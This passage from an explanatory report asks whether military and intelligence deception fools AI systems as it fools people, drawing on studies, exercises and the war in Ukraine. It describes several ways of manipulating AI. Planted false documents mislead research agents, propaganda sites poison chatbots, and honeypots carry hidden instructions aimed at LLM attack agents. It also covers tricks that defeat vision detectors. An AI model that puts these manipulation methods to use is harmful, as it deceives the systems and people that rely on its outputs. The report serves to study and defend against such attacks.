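| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
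| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

GPT-5.4 still retrieved at least one accurate record in every task, but it stopped searching sooner. Its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and it found a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. When the researchers supplied all the original records at once, it got every task right without the false document and 91 out of 100 with it. So it could usually work out the right answer when given all the records, but it didn't gather enough evidence when it had to search.

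The researchers describe this with a simple model. Suppose that disproving the false document takes m steps, and that at each step the agent has a probability s of stopping and accepting it. Even an agent that always answers correctly once it has the disproof will then give the false answer with this probability:

probability of the false answer = 1 − (1 − s)^m

An agent with a one-in-five chance of stopping at each of five steps has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, chance of stopping at one of them. Allowing more searches doesn't help an agent that has already stopped. The formula implies that a false report can succeed even if it can be disproved, as long as disproving it takes many steps.

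Of the tasks it had previously solved, GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer in 84% when the false document was a trade review, 83% when it was an official audit report, and 54% when it was a hedged, anonymous forum post. A general instruction to verify evidence raised the number of correct answers only from 12 to 28 out of 100. A more specific instruction to distinguish summaries from underlying records raised it to 67, but writing that instruction required knowing what form the deception would take.

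Zhu and colleagues found similar results in a less artificial setting, using 100 questions from an existing benchmark and real search results. Without planted documents, no report endorsed the false conclusion. With one planted document, an average of 54.7% of reports did, and adding more documents had little further effect, with a peak of 61% at three. Before the experiment, five models had each classified every planted document as misleading, and the research agents ran on three of those models. This suggests that a model may still rely on a false document when writing a report, even if it can identify the document as misleading when asked.

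The rate was 60% to 76% without defences, and 15% to 62% when the agent was told to corroborate its evidence, a second agent checked the finished report, or both. The checking agent searched the same collection, so it could find the false documents again and treat them as confirmation. Human analysts have the same problem when two apparently independent reports come from one planted source.

Other researchers think a single document is less powerful than this. The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues, who point out that modern agents follow up and cross-check, which often dilutes the effect of a single false page. They had much more success when they could add one controlled result to every search and make these results support the same story. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026),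 models accepted a false claim 88.1% of the time when one of ten search results was fabricated, and at least 98% of the time when five or more were. The old rule about controlling several channels seems to hold for machine readers whenever one channel isn't enough.

The other documents an agent can find may explain part of the disagreement. When *DRNOISE* replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer outright, GPT-5.4's correct answers rose from 12 to 63 out of 100, even though the false document was still there. A false report is most likely to mislead when it is the only document that answers the question directly and the truth is scattered in fragments, as is often the case with intelligence evidence.

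Neither of the two main experiments included human readers. A human analyst might also accept the trade review, in which case the deception would fool both, or might insist on seeing the delivery logs. The tasks also concerned suppliers and public questions, not enemy divisions. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI for analysing publicly available information, calls verification the stage most critical to reliability and the least explored. None of the papers it covers proposes a complete system for checking facts, tracing their sources and detecting deliberately false content.

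### False threat reports and propaganda sites

The survey describes the work of Ranade and colleagues (2021) as the most rigorous on deliberately false content. Their work also comes unusually close to directly testing whether deception that fools people also fools AI systems. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write false reports about threats to computer systems. They showed the false reports to security specialists along with genuine ones, and fed the false reports to an automated knowledge base, a program that extracts facts from reports and answers queries about them. The specialists were about as likely to accept the false reports as the genuine ones, and the knowledge base began to return wrong answers.

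The same false text therefore got past both specialists and software. The specialists had to judge whether a report was true, while the knowledge base stored whatever it extracted without checking whether it was true. A modern language model that can compare reports might have rejected some of the false reports, though the experiments with research agents give little reason for confidence.

Propaganda sites offer a test outside the laboratory. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites, publishes millions of articles a year but has few human readers. Some observers concluded that its intended audience was AI systems, which might absorb the articles in training, a form of data poisoning, or find them through a search. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network in about a third of their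 answers.

Alyukov and colleagues (2025) disputed this in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They found that only about 5% of the chatbot answers they collected repeated such claims. The answers referred to Pravda sites mostly when the question was about a topic that reliable sources had covered little. Alyukov and colleagues attributed the problem to these gaps, which researchers call data voids, rather than to successful manipulation of the models.

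The two audits used different questions, which probably explains much of the difference in their results. A tester who asks about an obscure rumour in the rumour's own words will find more repetition than one who asks what an ordinary user might. The *DRNOISE* result also supports the explanation based on missing sources, since a single clear and truthful report removed much of the false document's effect. That is less reassuring for intelligence work, where a deceiver can choose subjects on which the enemy has few good sources. Schuster and colleagues' result suggests that copies of one claim could still outweigh a better source when both reach the model.

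### Decoys in computer networks

The best evidence comparing humans and AI comes from computer security, where defenders have tried similar decoys on human intruders and AI agents. One such decoy is a honeypot, a machine with no legitimate users, so anyone who connects to it is probably an intruder. Defenders also plant fake files and passwords that raise an alarm when somebody uses them.

*Rouxii* (2026) summarises controlled studies of human attackers. In one, deception reduced an attacker's chance of identifying a real security weakness by about 22% on average. In the Tularosa study, 130 professionals who test networks by attacking them worked with or without decoys present, and with or without a warning that there might be some. The warning itself helped the defender, because those who received it made less progress and put in more effort, even when they couldn't reliably tell which machines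 were decoys.

Ordinary decoys can also fool AI agents that haven't been told what to look for. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that an attacking agent with no special instructions correctly identified widely available honeypots in only 19% of cases, but in 97% when its designers added a list of tell-tale signs to its prompt. These honeypots were open source, so anyone can study their code for faults, and a custom-made decoy might keep fooling agents for longer. An agent that fails to recognise a decoy also doesn't necessarily waste time on it.

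Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, gave attacking agents a limited budget and a rule for deciding when to abandon a suspicious machine. With a honeypot detector, the agents could use the budget effectively and break into real machines. In the Tularosa study, by contrast, a general warning slowed people down. The comparison is inexact because the agents received a method for handling suspicious machines rather than a general warning.

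Some defenders have designed new decoys for AI agents. One approach hides instructions in the decoy's text to make a language model reveal itself or abandon the attack. Like an adversarial patch, the instructions target the model, and a human intruder would ignore them. Developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions. Another approach changes the decoy as the attack proceeds. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes AgentSnare, which leaves a trail of clues leading to a decoy machine that a language model simulates. Its designers reported that agents broke into none of the real targets in 15 tasks, each attempted three times.

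It is harder to say how much of this success comes from deception because, as *Optional Traps* (2026) points out, few studies compare a network with decoys against one that has the same protections and no decoys. Without that comparison, researchers can't tell whether an agent failed because a decoy fooled it or because the computer was well protected. The human studies did include such controls, so the evidence that decoys hinder people is still firmer than the evidence that they hinder AI agents. The agents' advantage is that once someone has listed the tell-tale signs of a decoy, every copy of an agent can be given the list at once.

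## Exercises and wars in which automated systems were deceived

The honeypot trials have few military counterparts. The closest is a series of computer wargames in the 2000s, in which software and experienced soldiers tried to recognize the same opponents' feints and did about equally well. Most other public accounts describe exercises and battles in which decoys drew fire from a force that had automated sensors. People usually helped choose the targets, and often only the side that used the decoys has described what happened.

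### Feints against software and a human staff

DARPA, the U.S. Defense Department's research agency, ran a program called Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID) from 2004 to 2008. It aimed to build software that could estimate, during a battle, where the enemy was, what it would do next and how it was trying to deceive its opponent.

Ownby and Kott (2006) describe the first phase in *Reading the Mind of the Enemy*. A commander led 72 simulated infantry and five armoured vehicles against 60 insurgents in part of a city. In some games four experienced soldiers advised the commander, and in others RAID did. The same commander fought each battle both ways, several days apart. The five people who played the insurgents did not know whether the soldiers or RAID was advising the commander, and said afterwards that they couldn't tell.

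During this phase, the insurgent side attempted nine feints, which are movements meant to suggest an intention that a force doesn't have. RAID identified four and the human staff identified three.

The software had two main parts and worked differently from a modern detector. One part predicted the enemy's moves by searching through moves and countermoves, a little like a chess program, and by linking what each enemy team did to probable emotions and goals. The other looked for deception by combining what the commander's side could observe, what the insurgents would have to give up or risk to carry out a deception, and what they would gain if it worked. For example, an insurgent team that walks in plain view towards an unimportant building loses time and exposes itself to fire, so the walk makes sense mainly if it draws guards away from somewhere else. Experts wrote the first rules for judging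 such values, and automated learning then adjusted them.

So RAID mostly applied rules and game theory to an opponent's motives. It received every position as machine-readable data and never processed a photograph or a written report, so a rubber tank or a forged document could not have fooled it directly. It is closer to the forecasting software that Simpson discussed than to software that sorts satellite images.

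In this phase both sides also knew the location, strength and movement of every team on the map. The insurgents could hide only their purpose, as Hannibal did at Cannae. A successful feint therefore misled the human or software adviser about the purpose of accurately reported movements.

Nine feints are far too few to show which adviser was better, and Ownby and Kott say that the difference is not statistically significant. Two observers who each had a 40% chance of spotting any one of nine feints would still get different totals in about four out of five experiments. Ownby and Kott also don't make clear how many feints each adviser faced. The staff and the software both missed more than half if each faced nine, but they missed only two between them if the nine were spread across both sets of games. Because the advisers worked in separate games, the totals can't show whether the feints that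 fooled the staff would also have fooled the software. An adviser could also have caught every feint by calling every movement a feint, and Ownby and Kott give no count of false alarms.

Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, report that in later games each side began with information on only about 20–25% of its opponent, and the insurgents freely used concealment, ambushes and deception. The staff and the software both had to estimate where the rest were. To score an estimate, the researchers drew a circle around each estimated position and widened the circles until they contained half of the real positions, so a smaller radius meant a better estimate.

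| Measure | Human staff | RAID |
|---|---|---|
| Feints identified, first phase | 3 | 4 |
| Average battle score, second experiment | 72.3 | 75.5 |
| Later estimates accurate to within 50 metres | 9.6% | 33.9% |
| Radius that 60% of later estimates achieved | 115 metres | 76 metres |

The battle scores come from only nine pairs of games, and chance could explain the gap. The later results are clearer. Against an opponent who was trying to hide and mislead, the software had a better picture than the staff did, at least by this measure. In interviews after the first phase, participants said that the software kept track of every enemy team and that single events did not distract it. Their comments fit the argument that software lacks some of the habits that deceivers exploit in people.

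The comparison favoured the software in some ways, though. The staff had to draw their estimates on a screen in the middle of a battle and updated them about every 15 minutes, while RAID's estimates went straight into a log with a position for every minute. The score also counts only the best-located 50% of the enemy, and Kott and Milks concede that counting 60% could change the conclusions significantly. Nor do the published scores separate finding hidden teams from rejecting false ones, which is a different task.

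### A cardboard box and a fir tree

A later DARPA program, Squad X, tested a system much closer to a present-day detector. DARPA (2019) described the program's aim as making AI "a true partner" for infantry squads. The agency tried the system with U.S. Marines in California. Among other things, the developers wanted a sensor that would warn a squad when people approached.

Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells one test from a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who heard about it from Phil Root, a DARPA official who had managed Squad X. Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to train it to recognise people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach and touch it undetected, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more approached under a cardboard box, and Root could hear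 them giggling. Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked.

It is fairly certain that the Marines deceived the model itself, because no analyst handled the data between the sensor and the result. The model had learned to recognise people walking, and a person somersaulting or shuffling along in a box looks different. A sentry would have noticed the box at once. The tree is a less clear case of a disguise that fools only the model, because it is ordinary camouflage, and a man moving slowly enough behind it might have got some way past a tired sentry too.

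This is good evidence that a narrowly trained detector can miss things that are obvious to people. Like the zebra-striped trucks, it is weak evidence on whether a good dummy tank would fool a machine. The story also lacks a control, since nobody reports how many Marines the system would have caught that day if they had simply walked up to it. Part of the failure may therefore have come from a poor detector rather than clever Marines. Root had no obvious reason to invent a story that embarrassed his own program, but he told it as an anecdote without figures. Scharre said in 2023 that the test did not reflect what AI could do by then, and current models were trained on vastly more pictures of people in odd positions.

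### Decoy guns at Zhurihe

The Chinese army has described a much larger ruse at Zhurihe, its training ground in the Gobi Desert. In Chinese exercises, Red is the Chinese side and Blue plays the enemy (T2COM, 2026). According to Defense One, Blue opened fire one night on Red's artillery and seemed to destroy one battery after another. When Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, the exercise controllers stopped the action and announced that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's firing units.

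Red's commander said afterwards that he had placed decoy guns on the range, along with "professional stand-ins" that imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue, using its sensors and AI-assisted targeting, had fired at them and revealed where its own guns were. By the standard of Western doctrine, the deception was a complete success because Blue acted on a false belief and Red gained from it.

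It is much less certain that an AI model mistook the decoys for real guns. Blue's sensors evidently picked up the false signatures, and a person or a program then chose them as targets. But "AI-assisted" could describe a program that identified the guns by itself or one that only ranked a list people had drawn up. The account gives no number of decoys or of hits on real guns, and no indication of whether an officer looked at the images before Blue fired. It comes from the winning commander, through American writers who want U.S. forces to prepare for this kind of deception. Neither the commander nor the writers had much reason to discuss decoys that failed.

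The case also doesn't quite show that an old ruse works against AI. Chinese doctrine now treats an enemy's AI as a target, so Red may have designed the stand-ins with Blue's software in mind. Decoy guns alone would have been a better test.

Other Chinese claims are even harder to assess. Liu's *Chinese military force tricked a foreign spy plane in South China Sea* reports a Chinese military magazine's claim that a jamming vehicle created a false radar signature and deceived a foreign surveillance aircraft. The magazine did not identify the aircraft's country or give any operational details. If the claim is true, the vehicle deceived a sensor, and the error could then have reached a computer, the crew, or both.

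### False signals at American training centres

American accounts describe in more detail how detecting a target leads to firing on it. TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* (2025) describes an exercise at a U.S. training centre in Germany. A brigade of the 10th Mountain Division hid its real artillery and set up inflatable guns elsewhere, beside transmitters emitting a signal that the opposing force was known to look for. The opposing force picked up the signal, sent a drone or a scout to confirm that artillery was there, and fired at the decoys three times. The brigade's radars tracked the shells back to the opposing force's guns, which the brigade then "destroyed" with simulated return fire.

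The false transmission deceived a radio receiver that was working as designed. The inflatable gun then deceived a person, either a scout on the ground or someone watching the drone's video. The brigade commander doesn't describe any detector that labelled the guns by itself. His brigade's own 150 or more drones called and observed 90% of its artillery missions, but that doesn't necessarily mean that software interpreted the pictures. He also didn't say how many times the opposing force inspected a decoy and left it alone. Three successes would be impressive if there were only four inspections, but if there were forty, they would suggest that the checks usually worked.

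The opposing force at the National Training Center in California follows a similar sequence. Dolan (2025), in *Like Moths to a False Flame*, explains that its receivers find likely command posts from their radio emissions, a drone checks them, and an intelligence cell passes the confirmed targets to the artillery. The drones have little time over the area, so each stays only long enough to confirm a target. A false command post therefore has to fool a person who sees it only briefly, and its appearance and heat have to match the radio signals that drew the drone to it.

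Dolan, an intelligence trainer at the centre, thinks such decoys could waste the enemy's shells and expose its guns. The article is mostly advice and gives no success rate, but it describes a case in which the enemy could fire without a visual check. If defenders keep shooting down the drones sent to look at a false command post, the enemy may conclude that something valuable is there and fire on it. The radio receivers would have supplied the false information, but the decisive error would be a commander's inference that defenders would only protect a real post. A more accurate image detector would not prevent this, because it would have no image to analyse.

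### Sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

Armies were deceiving automated sensors long before machine learning became common. In Operation Igloo White, which began in the late 1960s, U.S. aircraft dropped microphones and vibration sensors along the North Vietnamese supply routes through Laos. The sensors radioed their signals to a computer centre in Thailand, where staff used the results to direct air strikes.

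Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, judge this expensive project "at best, mildly successful" and say that the enemy on the ground spoofed it easily. They don't say how or how often, so it is hard to know how much of the disappointing result came from deception rather than weather, broken sensors or bombs that missed.

The sensors were the weak point. A microphone records noise and a vibration sensor records shaking, but neither recording shows whether a loaded lorry caused it. Anyone who can make a similar noise can cause a false positive. A human listener with only the same recording would have had the same problem, so this kind of deception should transfer well between humans and machines. The computers in Thailand followed rules that engineers had given them, so they had no learned cues to confuse. Because the system worked at a distance, the staff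 there had to decide from the signals, whereas a soldier who heard engines by the roadside could walk over and look.

### Decoys in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced more decoys than any recent conflict, but for much of the war those decoys had to fool people. After visiting Ukraine, Scharre (2024) reported in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that both sides relied heavily on drones and that pilots flew most of them by remote control. A drone pilot would therefore usually see a dummy launcher in a field, and could overrule any detector that also examined the video.

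Ukraine was using dummy HIMARS rocket launchers by August 2022. *Ukraine is using a ghost army of fake HIMARS* (Slayton, 2022) describes them as a way to make Russia waste ammunition. In a typical Russian strike on an air-defence system, as Modern War Institute describes it, a satellite picks up radio emissions, analysts assess them as coming from a Patriot system, and a drone crew then flies there and looks for the launcher, the generator and the radar. A decoy therefore has to convince people at both stages. One example suggests that the setting can also help. TWZ reproduces a 2024 post about a convincing Ukrainian copy of a German-made air-defence system, which a Russian strike was suspected of destroying. The copy stood in the middle of a known air-defence base, where Russian analysts would have expected to find a real one.

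According to the summary of *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026), AI systems "could mistake a mannequin for a real soldier". This is plausible, because a mannequin in uniform has a soldier's shape and clothes, but the claim is only about what might happen. A remote pilot might make the same mistake, and a thermal camera on either an automated or a piloted drone might show that the mannequin is as cold as the trench around it.

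#### Drones that imitate drones

Russia's decoy drones are a stronger case, because they have to deceive radar before anyone sees them. Since 2024, Russia has launched the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya alongside its armed drones. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in the attacks, and says each costs less than $10,000. A Western surface-to-air missile can cost several hundred thousand dollars or several million. Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones that cost about $2,500, and has built its own long-range decoy to exhaust Russian air defences.

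A lens in each decoy imitates an armed drone's radar echo. Because the deception occurs at the sensor, it misleads any software that classifies targets by the echo, as well as human radar operators who see only the echo. In the terms of the earlier launcher example, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 for both.

However, the defender may lose money without being fooled. Suppose half of the approaching drones are armed, an interceptor costs $500,000 and always hits, and the defender cannot tell the drones apart. Firing at every drone makes sense if an armed one would do more than $1 million of damage, because the expected damage from each drone is then more than the price of an interceptor. The defender therefore spends $500,000 to shoot down each $10,000 decoy, knowing that it may be a decoy. This is an ambiguity-increasing deception, and it would work even against a perfectly rational commander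 or a well-designed program.

Maurin hypothesizes that the advantage will shrink once the defender has confirmed examples, because a system trained on them can learn to label a known false signature. RAND's simulated radar detector recovered this way after retraining on examples with corner reflectors. Maurin also hypothesizes that each decoy might still use up some of an analyst's attention or a classifier's computing capacity before the defender rejects it.

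#### Tyres on bombers

In 2023, satellite pictures showed car tyres laid across the wings and bodies of Russian bombers. Many people now cite the tyres as a trick against AI, but officials' explanations differ. A NATO official told CNN that year that the tyres were probably meant to protect the aircraft from drones, and that NATO didn't know whether they would have any effect. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it difficult for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft.

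Both officials were interpreting an opponent's behaviour from outside. Moore's explanation fits what laboratory tests suggest about unfamiliar textures and broken outlines. If it is right, the tyres were meant to fool a model, perhaps one in the guidance system of a missile or drone. A photo-interpreter can still recognise a bomber with tyres on it. But making an aircraft harder for a model to recognise doesn't necessarily make a weapon miss, and neither official cited a weapon that had missed for this reason. The tyres may have had more than one purpose.

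#### Voices, radio calls and news stories

Some of the clearest successes in Ukraine involved no automated judgement. Ryan and Singer describe an attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. Loudspeakers dropped by drones behind Russian lines played recordings of Ukrainian voices to make Russian soldiers think that Ukrainian troops were there. Dozens of unmanned ground vehicles and drones then attacked somewhere else and took a section of trench without any Ukrainian soldier crossing the front line. It is unclear how much the recordings contributed, since an attack by robots alone would have surprised the defenders anyway.

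Maurin's fake radio call at Pokrovsk also worked on people. It served as reconnaissance too, because the reaction to it revealed that the Russians already held the trench. The unit later used the same method to pretend that it still held ground while it evacuated survivors from elsewhere. In October 2026, Maurin acknowledged that any effect on automated classifiers is proposed and not observed, which is largely true of the public evidence from Ukraine as a whole. Maurin also notes that not every targeting chain is automated.

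In 2022, Ukraine let it be widely known that it would attack at Kherson in the south. It did so at the end of August, then attacked in force at Kharkiv in the north-east in September. *Assessing Deception Projection via OSINT* (Mitchell, 2024) counted how often English and Russian media and social media posts mentioned a Kherson counter-offensive between April and August. These mentions increased along with Russian troop movements. Mitchell connects this with the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe repeated statements.

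The intended target was the Russian command. Software may have collected and ranked some of the posts before they reached it, but the study doesn't examine that. Mitchell warns that social media data of this kind can't establish with confidence that the story caused the movements, and that confirming it would require classified sources. The movements could easily have prompted the story instead, because Russian troops heading towards Kherson would have given journalists something to write about. The story was also partly true, which makes it hard to say what a sceptical analyst or program should have concluded.

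### Why the failed part is hard to identify

Kott and Milks ran into the same problem when they tried to judge RAID, and they describe it with a formula. The true situation passes first through the deceiver, who alters some of the evidence, then through the observer, who collects what remains, and finally through the system that combines the reports:

estimate = fusion(observer(deceiver(true situation)))

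An estimate may be wrong because the deceiver was clever, the observer missed something, or the fusion system processed the data badly. Comparing the estimate with the truth measures all three at once, so the same software may do well against a clumsy deceiver and badly against a skilled one.

The same difficulty applies to the steps inside the enemy's system. Suppose that a detector accepts 90% of dummy guns and the analyst who checks its reports accepts 30% of those. The army will fire at 27% of the dummies. It will also fire at 27% if the detector accepts only 30% and an overtrusting analyst accepts 90% of those. A deceiver who counts shells landing on decoys, as the brigade in Germany did, can't tell whether the software or the analyst is the weak point. Either could explain the shots that Blue fired at Zhurihe.

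Failures are just as hard to attribute. PLA Daily (2021), the Chinese military's newspaper, describes an artillery squad that had always passed its camouflage tests. A sergeant in its brigade had designed a frame for covering the guns quickly, and four years earlier the frame had helped every gun escape reconnaissance in an exercise. The squad failed when the examiners switched from ordinary drone photographs to infrared images, which showed the gun's engine under the net. After a month of experiments, the squad found a remedy and passed.

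In this story a person, not an AI, examined the infrared picture, and the old camouflage failed because the sensor had changed. If the examiners had bought AI detection software along with the infrared camera, the squad might well have concluded that AI had defeated its net. Armies tend to introduce new sensors and new software together, so this mistake must be easy to make in a war, where nobody compares the new camera with the old one.

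The deceived side could often settle the question from its own records, which would show whether the detector reported the decoy, what score it gave, whether anyone opened the image and who approved the shot. But armies have good reasons to keep these records secret. The deceiver sees only the result, and usually only when the ruse works, since an enemy that recognises a decoy has no need to announce it. Published accounts of deception are therefore likely to over-represent successes.

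Kott and Milks dealt with this by judging the software against human experts who faced the same kind of opponent with the same kind of information. A skilled deceiver who made the software's estimates worse should also make the experts' estimates worse, so the gap between them would still give some indication of how well the software performed. This works only if the software's estimates stay close to the experts' whatever the deceiver does, which Kott and Milks call a reasonable assumption. But that amounts to assuming that a deception which misleads the experts will mislead the software about as much, which would be badly wrong in a case like the Marines' cardboard box. A fairer test would give recordings of the same deceptions, one at a time, to the software and to analysts working separately, and compare their errors on each.

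## What happens when a deception must pass the whole pipeline

Outside such a test, analysts usually see the software's answer before they form their own, or see nothing because the software found nothing. A deception may therefore be much more or less likely to fool the whole chain than any one part of it. No public study seems to have followed a deception from sensor to commander and measured that likelihood. Simple arithmetic can still show how the likelihood depends on the parts, and experiments have measured several of the human reactions.

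### Hiding and faking with several sensors

Suppose that a hidden rocket launcher has a 70% chance of escaping each of three sensors: a camera, a thermal camera and a radio receiver. (All the probabilities in these examples are invented.) If an alert from any one of them is enough to expose the launcher, it has to escape all three:

chance of staying hidden = 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or about 34%

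Two more sensors of the same quality would reduce the chance to about 17%. This is why Pikner has so little hope of hiding.

A decoy only has to satisfy the checks that the enemy actually makes. Suppose that it passes the detector with a probability of 0.9, a second sensor with 0.5, and a human reviewer who judges it independently with 0.6:

chance of acceptance = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.27, or 27%

If the second sensor is busy elsewhere and the enemy goes ahead without it, the chance doubles to 54%.

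The deceiver can also tolerate the enemy detecting some decoys. The enemy would accept two or three out of ten decoys as real on average, and at least one about 96% of the time. It would find six or seven out of ten hidden launchers.

Much of the difference between hiding and faking comes from the enemy's rule for combining sensor results. The table assumes that all three sensors examine both a launcher and a decoy. It also assumes that each sensor has a 0.7 probability of missing the launcher and a 0.5 probability of accepting the decoy as real.

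| What the enemy requires before reporting a target | Launcher stays hidden | Decoy accepted |
|---|---|---|
| An alert from any one sensor | 34% | 88% |
| Agreement between at least two | 78% | 50% |
| Agreement between all three | 97% | 13% |

An enemy that reacts to every alert is hard to hide from but easy to distract with decoys. If it waits for full agreement instead, it rejects most decoys but misses nearly every launcher. Armies can reduce this trade-off by using one sensor to raise the alarm and another to confirm it, as the opposing forces at the American training centres do with radio receivers and drones. The confirmation step will still reject some real launchers along with the decoys.

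Some sensor fusion models learn how to weigh their sensors instead of counting votes like this. Most of the public tests of these models come from research on self-driving cars. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* (2020) tested models that combine a camera with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They withstood an attack on one sensor better than models with only one sensor did. However, *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) attacked this kind of model through the camera alone, using a computed patch, even though the lidar contributes more to the model's accuracy.

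*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that a distorted camera image could dominate the combined result even when the radar data were sound. Moderate distortion did about as much damage as the strongest. Adding a sensor to a learned system may therefore not add a separate check. However, the experiments measured interference designed for machines, so they don't show how well a rubber decoy launcher would fool such a system.

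### Errors that go together

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that one sensor's failure to find the launcher doesn't change the chance that the next will fail. Often they won't be independent, because the same cover can hide a launcher from all three sensors. Suppose 70% of launchers are in tunnels, where no sensor finds them, and the rest are in open fields, where every sensor does. Each sensor still misses 70% of launchers, but the chance of escaping all three is 70% instead of 34%. At the other extreme, each sensor finds a different 30% of launchers, and only 10% stay hidden.

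The decoy's 27% chance of passing the whole pipeline has a similar range. It can rise to 50%, the pass rate of the strictest check, if the best decoys pass every check and the worst fail several, or fall to zero if each check catches different decoys.

The human reviewer is especially likely to make the same errors as the detector, because both may be looking at the same photograph. The more often decoys that fool the reviewer also fool the detector, the less protection an army gains by having one check the other's work.

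### What never reaches the analyst

Armed forces collect far more images than people can look at, so software performs triage, deciding what people should see first. The U.S. National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite and aerial images and runs part of the Maven program. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists directing analysts to "abnormal or significant activity in near real-time" among Maven's achievements.

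When analysts open only the images that a detector flags, they may never see an object it misses. If the detector finds 80 of 100 launchers, even perfect analysts can't find more than 80. If they also open one in fifty of the remaining images, they will see, on average, fewer than one of the 20 missed launchers.

Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025) reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, worried about threats that he or his analysts might miss. The agency wanted the next version of Maven to look for anomalies as well as known objects, which might help it catch a launcher disguised to look like something else.

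Analysts also have little time for extra checking. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. At that rate, a team of 20, the size Kahn and colleagues give for an American unit using Maven, would have 72 seconds of one person's time per decision. Some products don't go through an analyst at all. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* describes a standard notice that NGA puts on AI-generated intelligence to tell commanders that no person has touched it.

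Even when people do see the picture, a detector that flags nothing affects them. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) at Sandia National Laboratories, a U.S. government research centre, measured this in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*. They asked people recruited online to look for a perfect T among similar, lopsided letters on a cloudy background. Each person saw 120 pictures, 60% of which contained a T. In most of the experiments, blue boxes marked the letters that a simulated model had labelled as Ts.

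Without the boxes, 37 people found about 74% of the Ts. Another 208 people had boxes from models that judged between 50% and 95% of the pictures correctly. When the model missed a T, these people found it less than 70% of the time on average, whatever the model's accuracy, so they did worse on those pictures than people with no help. Only the second group had to hold a qualification for reliable online work, so the boxes may have done more harm than the comparison suggests.

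False alarms were much easier to catch, since people only had to look inside the box. With poor models, they almost always noticed that the marked letter was not a T. They noticed significantly less often when the model was right 95% of the time, though each person saw only two false alarms at that accuracy. A decoy is like a false alarm because the software points the reviewer to it, while a hidden unit is like a missed T, which the reviewer has to search for without knowing it is there.

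The targets in this experiment were letters rather than launchers, and they appeared in 60% of the pictures. Real targets are usually far rarer, and Matzen and colleagues note that people are bad at finding rare targets. The participants also saw every picture, whereas a triage system might never have shown them the unmarked ones. For both reasons, the experiment probably understates how much a detector's misses help a hidden unit.

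Omissions can also occur later, when a language model summarises the evidence. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) reports that models given a narrow task leave out hazards they would otherwise mention. Adding a second model to check the summary may not help much. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that language models reviewing AI-written clinical notes tend to overlook what is missing. No one appears to have tested either effect on intelligence summaries.

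A model can learn human analysts' weaknesses from the labels it is trained on. *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024) asked experts and non-experts to mark solar panels in aerial images. The annotators missed panels more often than they marked something that wasn't one, and they did worse where panels were scarce. If the people who label military images miss camouflaged vehicles in the same way, camouflage designed to fool people would also fool a detector trained on their labels. This is a plausible inference from the solar panel study, not a measured result.

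### Reviewers who defer to the machine

In the decoy example, the reviewer accepted 60% of the decoys that reached the end of the chain. Suppose instead that the reviewer trusts the software and accepts 95%:

chance of acceptance = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.4275, or about 43%

Without a reviewer, it would be 45%, so this reviewer provides almost no protection. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect this kind of deference when software combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation and the operator is short of time. They argue that such systems shape the decision before a person is involved. They give no measurements of how often operators defer.

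Kahn and colleagues did measure it, in an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. The researchers then gave them advice that was right or wrong at random, said it came from an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. They compared the cadets with 702 young people with some university education from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an earlier study of the general public in nine countries.

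In the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These figures include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. The public had more reason to take advice, because they had been right only 52% of the time during practice, close to chance, while the cadets had been right 77% of the time. The difference in switching remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

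Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of cases and the public in 45.1%. These figures are harder to accept because the number of trials used to calculate them equals the total number of easier trials with AI advice. They therefore seem to include people who already had the right answer and kept it. If so, they greatly overstate distrust.

The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, but about equally often for an AI and a person. A reviewer might therefore be less likely to question a deception that has fooled a well-tested system. The experiment didn't test what people do when the software gives no alert, so it provides no evidence about hidden units.

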